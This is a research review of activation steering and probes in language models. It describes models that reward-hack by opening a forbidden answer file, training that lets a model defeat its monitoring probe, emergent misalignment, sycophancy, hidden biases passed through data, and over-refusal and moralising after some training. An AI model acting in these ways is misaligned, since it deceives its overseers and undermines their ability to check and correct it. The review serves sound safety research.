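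The layer-by-layer measurements also don't show whether the change is shallow. One direction dominates the shifts from about layer 22 upwards, but none does in the lower layers, which could mean that those layers hardly changed or that they changed differently for each prompt. Reversibility doesn't show that a change is shallow either, because subtracting every weight change from a fine-tuned model restores the original exactly, however much the model had learned. A better test would check whether the preference survives paraphrases and counterfactual versions of a prompt, and whether probes at earlier layers detect anything new. Raina and colleagues list this kind of consistency as a goal for future methods.

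### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. This effect, in which narrow training causes broad harmful behaviour, is called emergent misalignment.

A shared direction would explain why fine-tuning a model on insecure code also makes it misaligned on other subjects. The easiest way to make insecure code more probable may be to shift activations towards something like general harmfulness, which would affect every other subject too. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found such a direction. Adding it made an ordinary model misaligned, and projecting it out of fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. OpenAI's 2025 paper on persona features reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders, which identified features associated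 with a misaligned persona. Instead of fine-tuning a model, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) trained a vector to make it write vulnerable code, and the same vector also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, compared steered and fine-tuned models directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B with LoRA on the insecure code, then ran 6,000 of the coding requests, without answers, through the original and fine-tuned models. They used the average difference between the two models' activations at each layer as that layer's steering vector. They then added the vectors to the original model at strength 3, throughout the prompt and for the first few tokens of the answer.

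The measure was the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge rated as both harmful and coherent. The original model scored near zero. Steering raised the share in all 16 categories of two benchmarks, and overall it produced more such answers than the fine-tuning it was derived from. On StrongREJECT, though, steering produced more than fine-tuning in only three of six categories, as many in one and slightly fewer in two.

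The steered answers also contained less stray code, and the steered model sometimes complied where the fine-tuned one refused. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also worked. In five other models with 4 to 32 billion weights, severity varied a lot with model size and layer, and middle-to-late layers usually gave the strongest effect.

Cao and colleagues take this to mean that steering is more dangerous than fine-tuning. But a strength of 3 moves activations three times as far as the fine-tuning did on average, so the two interventions weren't the same size. Increasing the strength further eventually reduced the score because the output became incoherent. The benchmarks also use openly harmful requests, so a vector could score highly just by weakening refusal. Weakened refusal is a narrower failure than volunteering harmful advice in reply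 to an innocent question, the behavior that made emergent misalignment surprising.

### A vector passed on through training data

Fine-tuning can also install a vector in the weights unintentionally. In subliminal learning, a biased teacher model writes data that looks unrelated to its bias, such as lists of random numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on that data picks up the bias. Earlier experiments biased the teacher with a prompt. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, used a steering vector instead, so researchers can look for the same vector in the student.

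The researchers trained each vector to make a target phrase probable, such as "owl" in answer to a question about favourite animals. They then added the vector to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote number sequences, discarded any output that wasn't purely numerical, and fine-tuned students on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. Across four small models, steered teachers passed on animal preferences far more reliably than prompted teachers. Steering the teacher also raised the probability students gave to whole statements, such as "AI is superior to humans", though the students still rarely produced them.

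Morgulis and Hewitt examined what had changed inside a student by averaging its activation shift over many prompts and taking the cosine similarity with the teacher's vector. The similarity was positive when they had added the vector to the teacher's activations, and generally negative when they had subtracted it. When they started steering the teacher at a later layer, the student's shift also matched the vector best at a later layer. Cosine similarity measures only direction, so a student whose activations moved a tiny distance straight along the vector would still score 1.

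In a second test, they froze an untrained copy of the student and trained a single vector on the number sequences. The result was so similar to the teacher's vector that another language model could often describe the hidden bias from the answers the student gave to neutral prompts with the trained vector added. Recovery was weaker for statements than for animals, and it failed when the teacher's bias had come from a prompt. This was a favourable case because the recovered vector had the same form as the teacher's, one direction added across a band of layers, and the method can't serve as a general scan for hidden biases.

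Researchers still disagree about how ordinary subliminal learning works. One proposed explanation is statistical ties between tokens in the unembedding, and another is the few positions in a sequence where differently biased teachers would choose different tokens. Blank and colleagues (2026) argue that a biased prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that only biases that act this way transfer.

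### Persona vectors

If training on bad data moves a model along a recognisable direction, a developer can look for that movement in advance. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in three parts in *Persona Vectors*, a project with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The first is extraction, which starts with a developer's description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite, and writes questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector is the difference between its mean activations for answers with the trait and for answers without it.

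The second is predicting whether a dataset will strengthen a trait. For each training example, a developer can take the dot product of the persona vector with the model's activations on the training answer, then do the same for the answer the model would have given by itself. If the training answers have higher dot products on average, fine-tuning on them will probably strengthen the trait. The developer can then remove the examples with the largest increases before training.

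The third method, preventative steering, adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose that fitting the data requires an activation to move by (3, 1), where the first number measures the trait and the second a useful skill. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights learn both. If (3, 0) is already being added, the weights only need to learn (0, 1), which is what remains when the vector is removed. If (5, 0) were added instead, the weights would learn (−2, 1), leaving the model with less of the trait than it started with. The method depends on the trait and the skill lying in different directions, and on the added vector being about the right size.

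### Finding the data behind a behaviour

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, extended the prediction step to DPO. It began with a fault that arose naturally in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after DPO. Both checkpoints refused harmful requests, but the later one often complied when a request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

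The method describes the behaviour and the training data with the same kind of vector:

1. For a prompt where the earlier checkpoint refuses and the later one complies, run both answers through the earlier checkpoint and subtract the refusal's average activation from the other's. Average the result over 150 such prompts.
2. For each training pair, subtract the rejected answer's average activation from the preferred answer's.
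3. Rank the pairs by their cosine similarity with the vector from step 1.

In the pairs at the top, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut harmful answers by 63%, without worsening results on tests of mathematics, instruction-following or needless refusal. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs cut harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. The answers in the dataset came from 20 language models, and leaving out the four worst models cut harmful answers by 84%.

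With 30,000 pairs removed, this beat both a ranking by GPT-5-mini and a gradient-based method, though those two did better with the smallest number removed. Goodfire puts the cost of ranking the data at about $30, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for GPT-5-mini. The $30 doesn't include building the vector, so the method is cheap only for someone who already has examples of the behaviour. To find suitable prompts, Goodfire started with 8,000 candidates and had both checkpoints answer each one 100 times with the formatting instruction and 100 times without it. That works out to 3.2 million answers for GPT-5-mini to grade, about four times as many as the training set contains.

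### When the fault isn't in any one example

A follow-up from the same company describes a case where filtering has little effect. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied OLMo 3 7B, which becomes more sycophantic during DPO. They measured how often the model gives way when a user asks a factual question and then says its answer is wrong. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the training examples sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones. Using a sycophancy probe to choose 30,000 pairs to remove reduced the sycophancy only slightly.

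The likely cause is how the pairs were made. A large Qwen model wrote most of the preferred answers and a tiny one wrote the rejected ones, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. DPO trains on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, which may teach sycophancy even when no single answer shows it. This resembles subliminal learning, and it leaves no obvious examples to filter out.

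Fel and colleagues had more success by changing what the model could learn from the same pairs. Let s be the amount by which the model favours the preferred answer, and v a sycophancy direction of length one, computed as a difference in means. They added a penalty on the square of

(∇s·v)(h·v)

The first factor is how much s would change if the activation moved along v, and the second is how much of v the activation contains. The penalty is zero if the preference doesn't depend on sycophancy, even when the model represents sycophancy. With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept the benchmark gains from training. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion weights.

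Preventative steering with the same direction was one of the few other methods that helped, but Fel and colleagues call its results good in one place and moderate in another. Filtering, penalising sycophantic examples and asking for sycophancy in the training prompts all did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces the benefits of training along with the sycophancy.

### Removing a concept while the model trains

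Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach to preventative steering. It projects an unwanted direction out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the data without it. However, the layers below the projection are still training and may learn to pass on the same information in another way.

For example, suppose a model writes a legitimate feature c and an unwanted feature u to separate coordinates, (c, u), and adds them to get the correct output, c + u. If we delete the second coordinate, the output becomes c and the error is −u. Gradient descent can reduce this error by making the model write a little of u into the first coordinate, giving c + ku. If the output weights stay fixed, k rises to 1 and the output is c + u again, even though the second coordinate is still being deleted.

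Fel and colleagues prove the general version for a two-layer linear model. Just after the projection, the new encoding grows at a rate of about

‖Pw‖β

where Pw is the part of the output weights that survives the projection and β measures how useful the unwanted feature is for the task. The encoding grows along a direction that the output already reads. If β is zero, nothing pulls the concept back. Concept ablation should therefore be safest when the model can fit the data perfectly well without the concept, as may be true of insecure code and general malice, and least reliable when the concept is the best predictor available.

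Recomputing the direction from time to time, the obvious remedy, does not always stop a network from using the feature. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small nonlinear network by recomputing the projection at various intervals. With 20 steps or more between updates, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time. With 10 or fewer, linear probes could barely detect the feature (R² of at most 0.014), but a nonlinear probe could still read it almost perfectly. The network's accuracy was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806 and far above the 0.652 it could have reached without the feature.

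The network had encoded the feature in a product. If the feature u and another value c are each +1 or −1, the network can store them as the pair (c, cu). When u = 1, the possible activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and when u = −1, they are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and no linear probe can separate them. A later layer can recover u by multiplying the two numbers. This was one run of a toy network, but Fel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image classifier after removing information about the background from one layer. Linear probes failed at that layer but a nonlinear probe succeeded, and linear probes worked again two layers later.

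### Using a probe's reading as a reward

Reinforcement learning can use activation directions without editing any activations. A probe reads the model's activations while the model runs, and the probe's output becomes part of the reward. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (February 2026) applied this method to hallucination and reported that the model made fewer false statements and that the probe still worked as a monitor after training. Fel and colleagues applied the method to cheating in a November 2026 paper.

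They gave Qwen3.5-9B arithmetic puzzles along with a file containing the answer, which it was told not to open. A probe scored each attempt for signs of cheating, and training subtracted the score from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

The variable s is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's score exceeds the average of 32 attempts at the same puzzle, and λ is at most 0.4. With λ at 0.4, an attempt that earned 1 point but scored two standard deviations above average would keep 0.2 points.

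With the ordinary reward, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time within ten updates. Subtracting a random direction's reading instead changed nothing. With the probe, cheating almost disappeared and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles without the file. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that played no part in training:

| Training on arithmetic | Opened the answer file in chess | Solved without it |
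|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a frozen model's activations | at most 0.4% | 71% |

The chess scores are more convincing than the 96–98% on arithmetic, which may partly reflect a second shortcut. The arithmetic prompt gave an interval for the target number, and the target was always the lowest value in it. A model that noticed this would count as solving the puzzles honestly.

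It is also unclear how much the probe was needed, since opening a file leaves a plain record. Fel and colleagues found that discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one run out of three, but their baselines did not include a simple penalty for opening it. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small arithmetic experiment in which the cheats that emerged were simple and easy to verify from the output. Subtler cheats, which might justify a probe, arose so rarely that training had no chance to reinforce them.

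### Does training against a probe spoil it?

Many researchers avoid this kind of training because the model might learn to fool the probe instead of behaving better, and they would then lose a way to monitor it. How likely this is depends on how the probe's score is used to update the weights.

When the score serves only as a reward, training makes some attempts more probable and others less so, as with any reward. When gradient descent also runs back through the score, it can adjust the activations directly so that the same text gets a better reading. Fel and colleagues tried both routes on the arithmetic puzzles and in a second experiment, which trained two chat models to give fewer harmful answers. The table shows how well the probes worked afterwards:

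| Probe | Arithmetic (balanced accuracy) | Harmful answers (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Original probe, score used only as a reward | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Original probe, gradient through the score | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| New linear probe, gradient through the score | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

Sending the gradient through the score nearly ruined the original probe, while using the score only as a reward did modest damage. After 400 updates on one of the chat models, the first method left the probe with an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as *safer* than harmless ones. In both experiments a new linear probe recovered the information, so it had moved rather than disappeared.

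Training that kept the probe intact could still lead to bad behaviour. Rewards based on a frozen copy's harmfulness direction cut the chat models' harm scores from about 0.7 to 0.01, while running the gradient through a probe cut them to 0.16 and 0.19. But the models trained on these rewards also refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% for the other method. With longer training, their answers turned into moralising or repeated refusals, which still scored as harmless on the frozen copy.

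Fitting a new probe also requires labelled examples of the behaviour. On the arithmetic task, Fel and colleagues tested their probes by running the *original* model's attempts through the trained model. This shows that the trained model still represents the old kind of cheating in a readable way, but not that a probe would catch a new kind that training had favoured because the probe used in training missed it. Nobody would have labelled examples of that new kind to fit another probe.

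The models were also roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, according to Booth's TIME report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Thomas Fel told the magazine that larger models represent concepts more cleanly, which should make probes more accurate. But a larger model trained for longer would also have more ways around a probe, and Fel and colleagues leave open whether their results will hold at that scale.

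## Reliability and side effects

Most of the steering scores so far are averages over many prompts, and an average can rise while many individual results get worse. Suppose a vector raises the score for a behaviour by 3 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 2 points on 30 others. The average gain is

(70 × 3 − 30 × 2) / 100 = 1.5

The vector looks useful, but it has the opposite of the intended effect on 30% of the prompts. Even a vector that has the intended effect on every prompt can make the model worse at something else.

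### Variation between inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for this kind of variation early on. They took 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about personas and attitudes, and extracted vectors with Contrastive Activation Addition for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. In each question, one answer matches the behaviour and the other doesn't. Their measure is the gap between the model's scores for the two answer tokens, before the softmax:

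gap = score(matching answer) − score(other answer)

They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the gaps, and called its slope "steerability". If the gap is −2 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 3 at strength 1, the slope is 2.5. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between inputs and some were negative, including almost half on several datasets. The slopes tended to gather around one value when steering worked well, but often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, when it worked badly.

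*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B. Steering moved the gap in the wrong direction on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

These shares don't measure how many answers got worse. If steering lowers a gap from 5 to 3, the matching answer is still about 20 times as likely as the other answer, down from 148 times. If steering raises a gap from −5 to −3, the other answer is still more likely. The share of wrong-way inputs measures how predictable steering's effect is, but a developer also needs to know how many answers flip.

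Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the question format. They had balanced which letter or word stood for the behaviour, but many vectors still worked much better when one particular letter or word was the matching answer. Balancing the data can't make the model respond equally to the vector in both cases. A vector that widens the gap by 4 when the matching answer is "A" and by 0 when it is "B" still has an average effect of 2.

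The vectors generally still worked when Tan and colleagues changed the system prompt or the user's message, though less well than on the original prompts. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem for alignment because developers most need steering in situations that change the model's behavior.

### What predicts whether a behaviour can be steered

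The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models that Tan and colleagues tested. This suggests looking at the activations used to compute the steering vector, where Braun and colleagues found two useful signs.

One predictor of how reliably steering works is agreement among the individual difference vectors. Contrastive Activation Addition averages one such vector per question to get the steering vector. If two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosines are only 0.32. All four differences have the same length, but in the second case most of each one cancels, so the steering vector represents neither question well. Datasets with higher average cosines had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering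 pushed the model in the wrong direction.

The other sign is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the joint paper, measures this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋) / 2)

d′ is calculated from the means and variances of the activations' positions along the vector. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1. In that case, if the positions in each group are normally distributed, a random matching activation lies further along the vector than a random non-matching one only 76% of the time.

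Two simple remedies also look unpromising, based on the thesis's results. Collecting more examples probably won't help much, because most vectors built from 150 examples already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to a vector built from 500, and the main tests used 250. Rewriting the extraction prompts didn't help much either. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 to one another, but none steered clearly better than the rest.

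Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to approximate many behaviours, which may have a curved representation. Poor separation along the steering vector is weak evidence for this by itself, because two groups can overlap along the line between their means and still separate cleanly along another straight line, as the thesis illustrates.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors more widely, on 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best one is a signal-to-noise ratio:

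SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of matching activations + total variance of the others)

where v is the difference in means. In the first section's example, the matching activations were (2, 1) and (4, 1), the others were (0, 1) and (2, −1), and v was (2, 1). The squared length of v is 5. The matching group has a total variance of 1 and the other group 2, so the ratio is 5/3.

The table shows how closely each measure tracked steerability. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

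| Measure | Correlation, range over six models | After removing dataset effects | After removing layer effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement of differences with v | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity (how easily a plane separates the groups after random projection) | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

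Across all models combined, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for about 58% of the variance in steerability. A developer can compute the ratio from activations already recorded for the vector, so checking it before steering takes little extra computation.

These correlations show only that the ratio tracks a vector's average effect, because Bhattarai and Alhanai define steerability as the slope of the *average* gap. They don't show whether the ratio predicts how many inputs the vector moves the wrong way. Part of the correlation may also come from the length of v, since a longer v moves activations further at the same strength, which tends to raise the slope, and its squared length is the numerator of the ratio.

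Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the ratio detects by building artificial activations from a known target direction plus random amounts of other directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the extracted vector matched the true direction. Its correlation with the number of other directions active at once was −0.33, and it had no correlation with how much the directions overlapped. A low ratio may therefore mean that averaging missed a good direction. But the researchers built a true direction into the artificial data, so this test can't show whether a hard-to-steer behaviour in a real model has one. Their tests on real models, like Braun's, used only multiple-choice questions.

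### Looking for a better vector

If averaging sometimes misses the direction, a better extraction method might make steering more reliable. A February 2026 paper in *Science* used Recursive Feature Machines (RFM) to extract vectors for 512 concepts and found that newer and larger models were more steerable.

An earlier version, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), sets out the algorithm. It starts with activations labelled for how strongly a concept is present, and repeats three steps:

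1. Fit a flexible predictor of the label, using kernel ridge regression, which can follow curved relationships.
2. At each example, compute the gradient g of the prediction with respect to the activation. Average the matrices ggᵀ over all the examples.
3. Use the square root of this average to stretch the activations along the directions that affected the prediction most, then fit again.

The concept vector comes from the top eigenvector of the averaged matrix, the direction along which the predictions are most sensitive overall. Suppose the prediction rises along a direction and then falls, so the gradients at two examples are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The gradients average to zero, but the matrix ggᵀ is the same for both, so the method still finds the direction (2, 1). The matrix doesn't determine the sign, however. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* chooses the sign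 that correlates positively with the labels. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) treats RFM as one of five interchangeable ways to extract a vector, alongside the difference in means, principal components, linear regression, and logistic regression.

The *Science* result is an encouraging sign that steering can work broadly. The early criticism relied heavily on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, and Tan and colleagues tested only two models, too few to show a trend with size. If newer models are easier to steer, some of the failures may have been specific to older ones.

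A higher success rate over 512 concepts doesn't settle whether steering works reliably on individual inputs, because a vector can succeed for a concept overall and still push some prompts the wrong way, as in the opening example. RFM's flexible predictor helps to find a direction, but adding the resulting vector at a fixed strength still shifts the activations by the same amount for every prompt. Answering Tan and colleagues would require measuring how the effect varies across prompts for each concept, in both old and new models.

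### Choosing the layer for each input

The best place to steer may also depend on the input. Suppose a unit in the model outputs max(0, x), and steering adds 2. If x is 1, adding 2 before or after the unit gives 3. If x is −5, adding 2 before the unit leaves the output at 0, while adding it afterwards gives 2.

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) steered each input at whichever layer worked best for it, using 13 of Tan and colleagues' datasets. Average steerability rose by 55% on Llama-2-7B and 86% on Qwen-1.5-14B. The best layer for an input was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer on Llama and 6.5 on Qwen. These gains are an upper limit, because finding the best layer requires trying them all, and picking the best of 32 or 40 results partly rewards chance.

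Their practical method trains a small network to predict the layer from an embedding of the prompt. They combined it with ordinary extracted vectors and with an existing method that predicts a different vector for each input. The table gives the share of inputs with a positive slope:

| Steering method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same vector, same layer | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Same vector at each layer, layer chosen for each input | 84.6% | 85.4% |
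| Vector predicted for each input, same layer | 89.9% | 87.5% |
| Vector and layer both chosen for each input | 91.8% | 91.8% |

On Llama, choosing both the vector and the layer cut the share of inputs without a positive slope from about 25% to 8%. Changing the vector helped more than changing the layer, which fits the earlier argument that a constant shift works only to the extent that inputs need the same change. The predictor achieved only part of the possible gain. With ordinary vectors, it raised average steerability by about 19% on Llama and 12% on Qwen.

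The improvement was smaller on open-ended answers. For truthfulness on Llama, choosing the layer raised the share of steerable inputs from 63.8% to 64.7%. For safety, the share rose from 47.7% to 55.9%, so the vectors still failed to help on more than 40% of inputs. Gadgil and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate the text for fluency, repetition and coherence, and found that answers steered at strength 1 did not differ substantially from unsteered ones. Reliability and text quality therefore appear to be separate problems, because a vector can leave the prose intact and still push the answer the wrong way.

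### How side effects arise

A steering vector can change more than its target concept because directions for different concepts overlap. Adding αv to an activation changes its dot product with any other direction f by α(f·v). If v = (1, 0) and f = (0.6, 0.8), adding 2v moves the activation by 1.2 along f, even if the goal was to change only the concept that v represents.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) extracted vectors for 1,036 concepts. The vector for warmth versus coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035, compared with a typical magnitude of about 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Its cosines with related concepts were much higher. The concepts were still distinct, because in all three models tested, each vector's distance from its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the estimated noise in its direction. A vector can therefore be a precise estimate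 of one concept and still move activations along the directions of many others.

A large vector also pushes activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. Xu and colleagues used this to explain the loss of competence at high strengths.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn the overlap problem into something one can minimise. Let h be the original activation, scaled to length one, and d the target direction, also of length one. They look for a new activation x that also has length one and has a chosen cosine c with d:

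‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = c

Many activations satisfy both conditions. In three dimensions they form a circle around d, like a line of latitude around a pole. To choose among them, take any other feature direction f. Steering changes the reading along f by f·(x − h). Squaring this change, so that increases and decreases both count, gives

(f·(x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀ f fᵀ (x − h)

Averaging over all the other features affects only the middle part, so the expected damage is

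J(x) = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ is the average of f fᵀ

If the features are spread evenly in every direction, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and J depends only on the distance between x and h. The best x then comes from rotating h directly towards d until its cosine with d reaches c, which is called spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp. When the features bunch together, a less direct rotation can do less damage.

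For example, let d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 1, 0) and c = 0.6. Slerp gives x = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the only other features are (0.8, 0, 0.6), which overlaps with d, and (0, 1, 0). Slerp changes their readings by 0.48 and −0.2, so the squared changes sum to 0.27. The activation (0.6, 0.71, −0.37) has the same length and the same cosine with d, but its squared changes sum to only 0.15, because its negative third coordinate offsets part of the increase in the first feature's reading.

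Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace the average of f fᵀ with the average of h hᵀ over activations from ordinary text. Their method, COAST, reaches x in small steps that keep the vector's length and its cosine with d fixed. They prove that COAST finds the minimum as the step size approaches zero.

This substitute protects the directions that ordinary activations use most, which conflicts with keeping activations in their normal range. Suppose activations average zero and usually vary by about 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another. A shift of 1 is unremarkable along the first axis and extreme along the second, but COAST's objective gives the first shift a penalty of 100 and the second a penalty of 0.01. The two explanations of side effects therefore lead to nearly opposite edits, and the better choice depends on which kind of damage matters more.

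Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They measured how often steering produced the target behaviour and the models' accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. When both methods produced that behaviour equally often, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with ordinary vector addition.

Most of this advantage seems to come from rotating the activation instead of lengthening it. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST's success rate was between 0.7 percentage points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of Slerp, which ignores the geometry of other features, on the four models. Its accuracy was within 0.3 points of Slerp's. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the cases where Slerp did better to step sizes that were too large, but the differences were small even where COAST did better.

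They also report that J predicts lost accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B. But the points they compared came from different steering strengths. Stronger steering both raises J and lowers accuracy, so the plain distance between x and h might predict the losses just as well.

### Coherence in longer answers

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a steered model still writes well. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers and conversations from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They gave each model a system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes or dismiss people in distress, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

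One study compared a fixed vector with two methods that check each token before changing it. Both methods use a logistic regression probe to set a boundary along the steering direction, and leave activations already on the desired side unchanged. If the boundary is at 2 and a token is at 1, one method moves it to a chosen target, such as 5, while the other reflects it across the boundary to 3. Both leave a token at 4 where it is. A fixed vector that adds 4 to everything would move these two tokens to 5 and 8, so it overshoots the target most on tokens that needed no correction.

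All three methods worked in single answers from Llama. At their best layers, they scored about 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty and about 71 to 78 for compassion, with coherence between about 87 and 95. Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a normally prompted model, which partly explains the high coherence. The margin for error could be narrow, since the fixed vector for compassion worked best at layer 29 but coherence collapsed beyond layer 30 at high strengths. Their coherence score covers only fluency, structure and grammar, so a well-written answer to the wrong question could still score well.

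In conversations of 5 or 10 turns, the fixed vector made the model repeat itself, both within answers and across turns. The selective methods caused much less repetition and kept the restored trait. The fixed vector also lowered scores the most on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. The reflecting method lowered them the least, and moving tokens to a target did nearly as well except when steering Llama towards honesty.

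One likely reason is that a fixed vector keeps steering the model after its behavior has already changed. In a long conversation, each answer also becomes part of the next prompt, so a small distortion can compound. Herbster and colleagues report that the honesty vector also worked outside the setting that produced it, including on a standard honesty benchmark and in a model with emergent misalignment.

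### Fine-tuning has side effects too

Fine-tuning can make a model forget skills that the new training data don't cover, and it can undo earlier safety training. Herbster and colleagues cite research in which even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering vectors built for harmless purposes can also weaken a model's refusals.

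Few studies compare the damage from steering and fine-tuning on the same model and task. The clearest comparison is the TruthfulQA experiment in *Don't Lose Focus*, where steering preserved general abilities better than LoRA did. Other kinds of steering can do far more harm, as the MMLU losses from Painless Activation Steering showed. Perin and colleagues found that combining three steering vectors damaged mathematical ability, while combining three weight edits preserved it. Those weight edits weren't fine-tuning, but they show that changing activations isn't inherently less harmful than changing weights. The strength and precision of an edit seem to matter more than whether it changes activations or weights.

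If steering causes damage, a developer can easily switch it off or, as Herbster and colleagues did, apply the vector only to the tokens that need it.

The comparison between steering and fine-tuning is weakest on reliability, because Braun and colleagues and Gadgil and colleagues counted wrong-way inputs only for steered models. Fine-tuning may also lower the score on some inputs while raising the average, so there is no baseline for judging a wrong-way share of one third. One could get a baseline by training a LoRA on the same pairs of answers, matching its average gain to the steering vector's, and counting the inputs on which each method narrows the gap between the two answers.

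## How developers use steering on their own models

Most of the experiments described so far steered models that anyone can download. Companies that sell access to models can also steer their own, and Anthropic has published the most about doing so. In May 2024 it briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one SAE feature turned up so far that the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. This was a demonstration, like Google's experiments on Gemini mentioned earlier. Since then Anthropic has used steering mostly to test models before release. Its researchers have also worked on a more selective kind of steering meant to keep a model in character.

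### The Assistant Axis

Developers train a chat model to play one character, a helpful assistant, but it can still play many others. In *The Assistant Axis*, a project with Anthropic, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant's position among these characters in activation space. They needed access to activations, so they used other companies' open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

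Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. After another language model filtered out the answers that ignored the role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over the remaining answers. A role that a model played fully in some answers and only partly in others gave two vectors, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

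Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Here that direction ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the roles had similar positions along it in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The models' ordinary answers were 3% of the range from the consultant end, but near the middle on each of the next nine components.

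The Assistant Axis is a difference in means, calculated by subtracting the average of the role vectors from the average activation for ordinary answers. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71.

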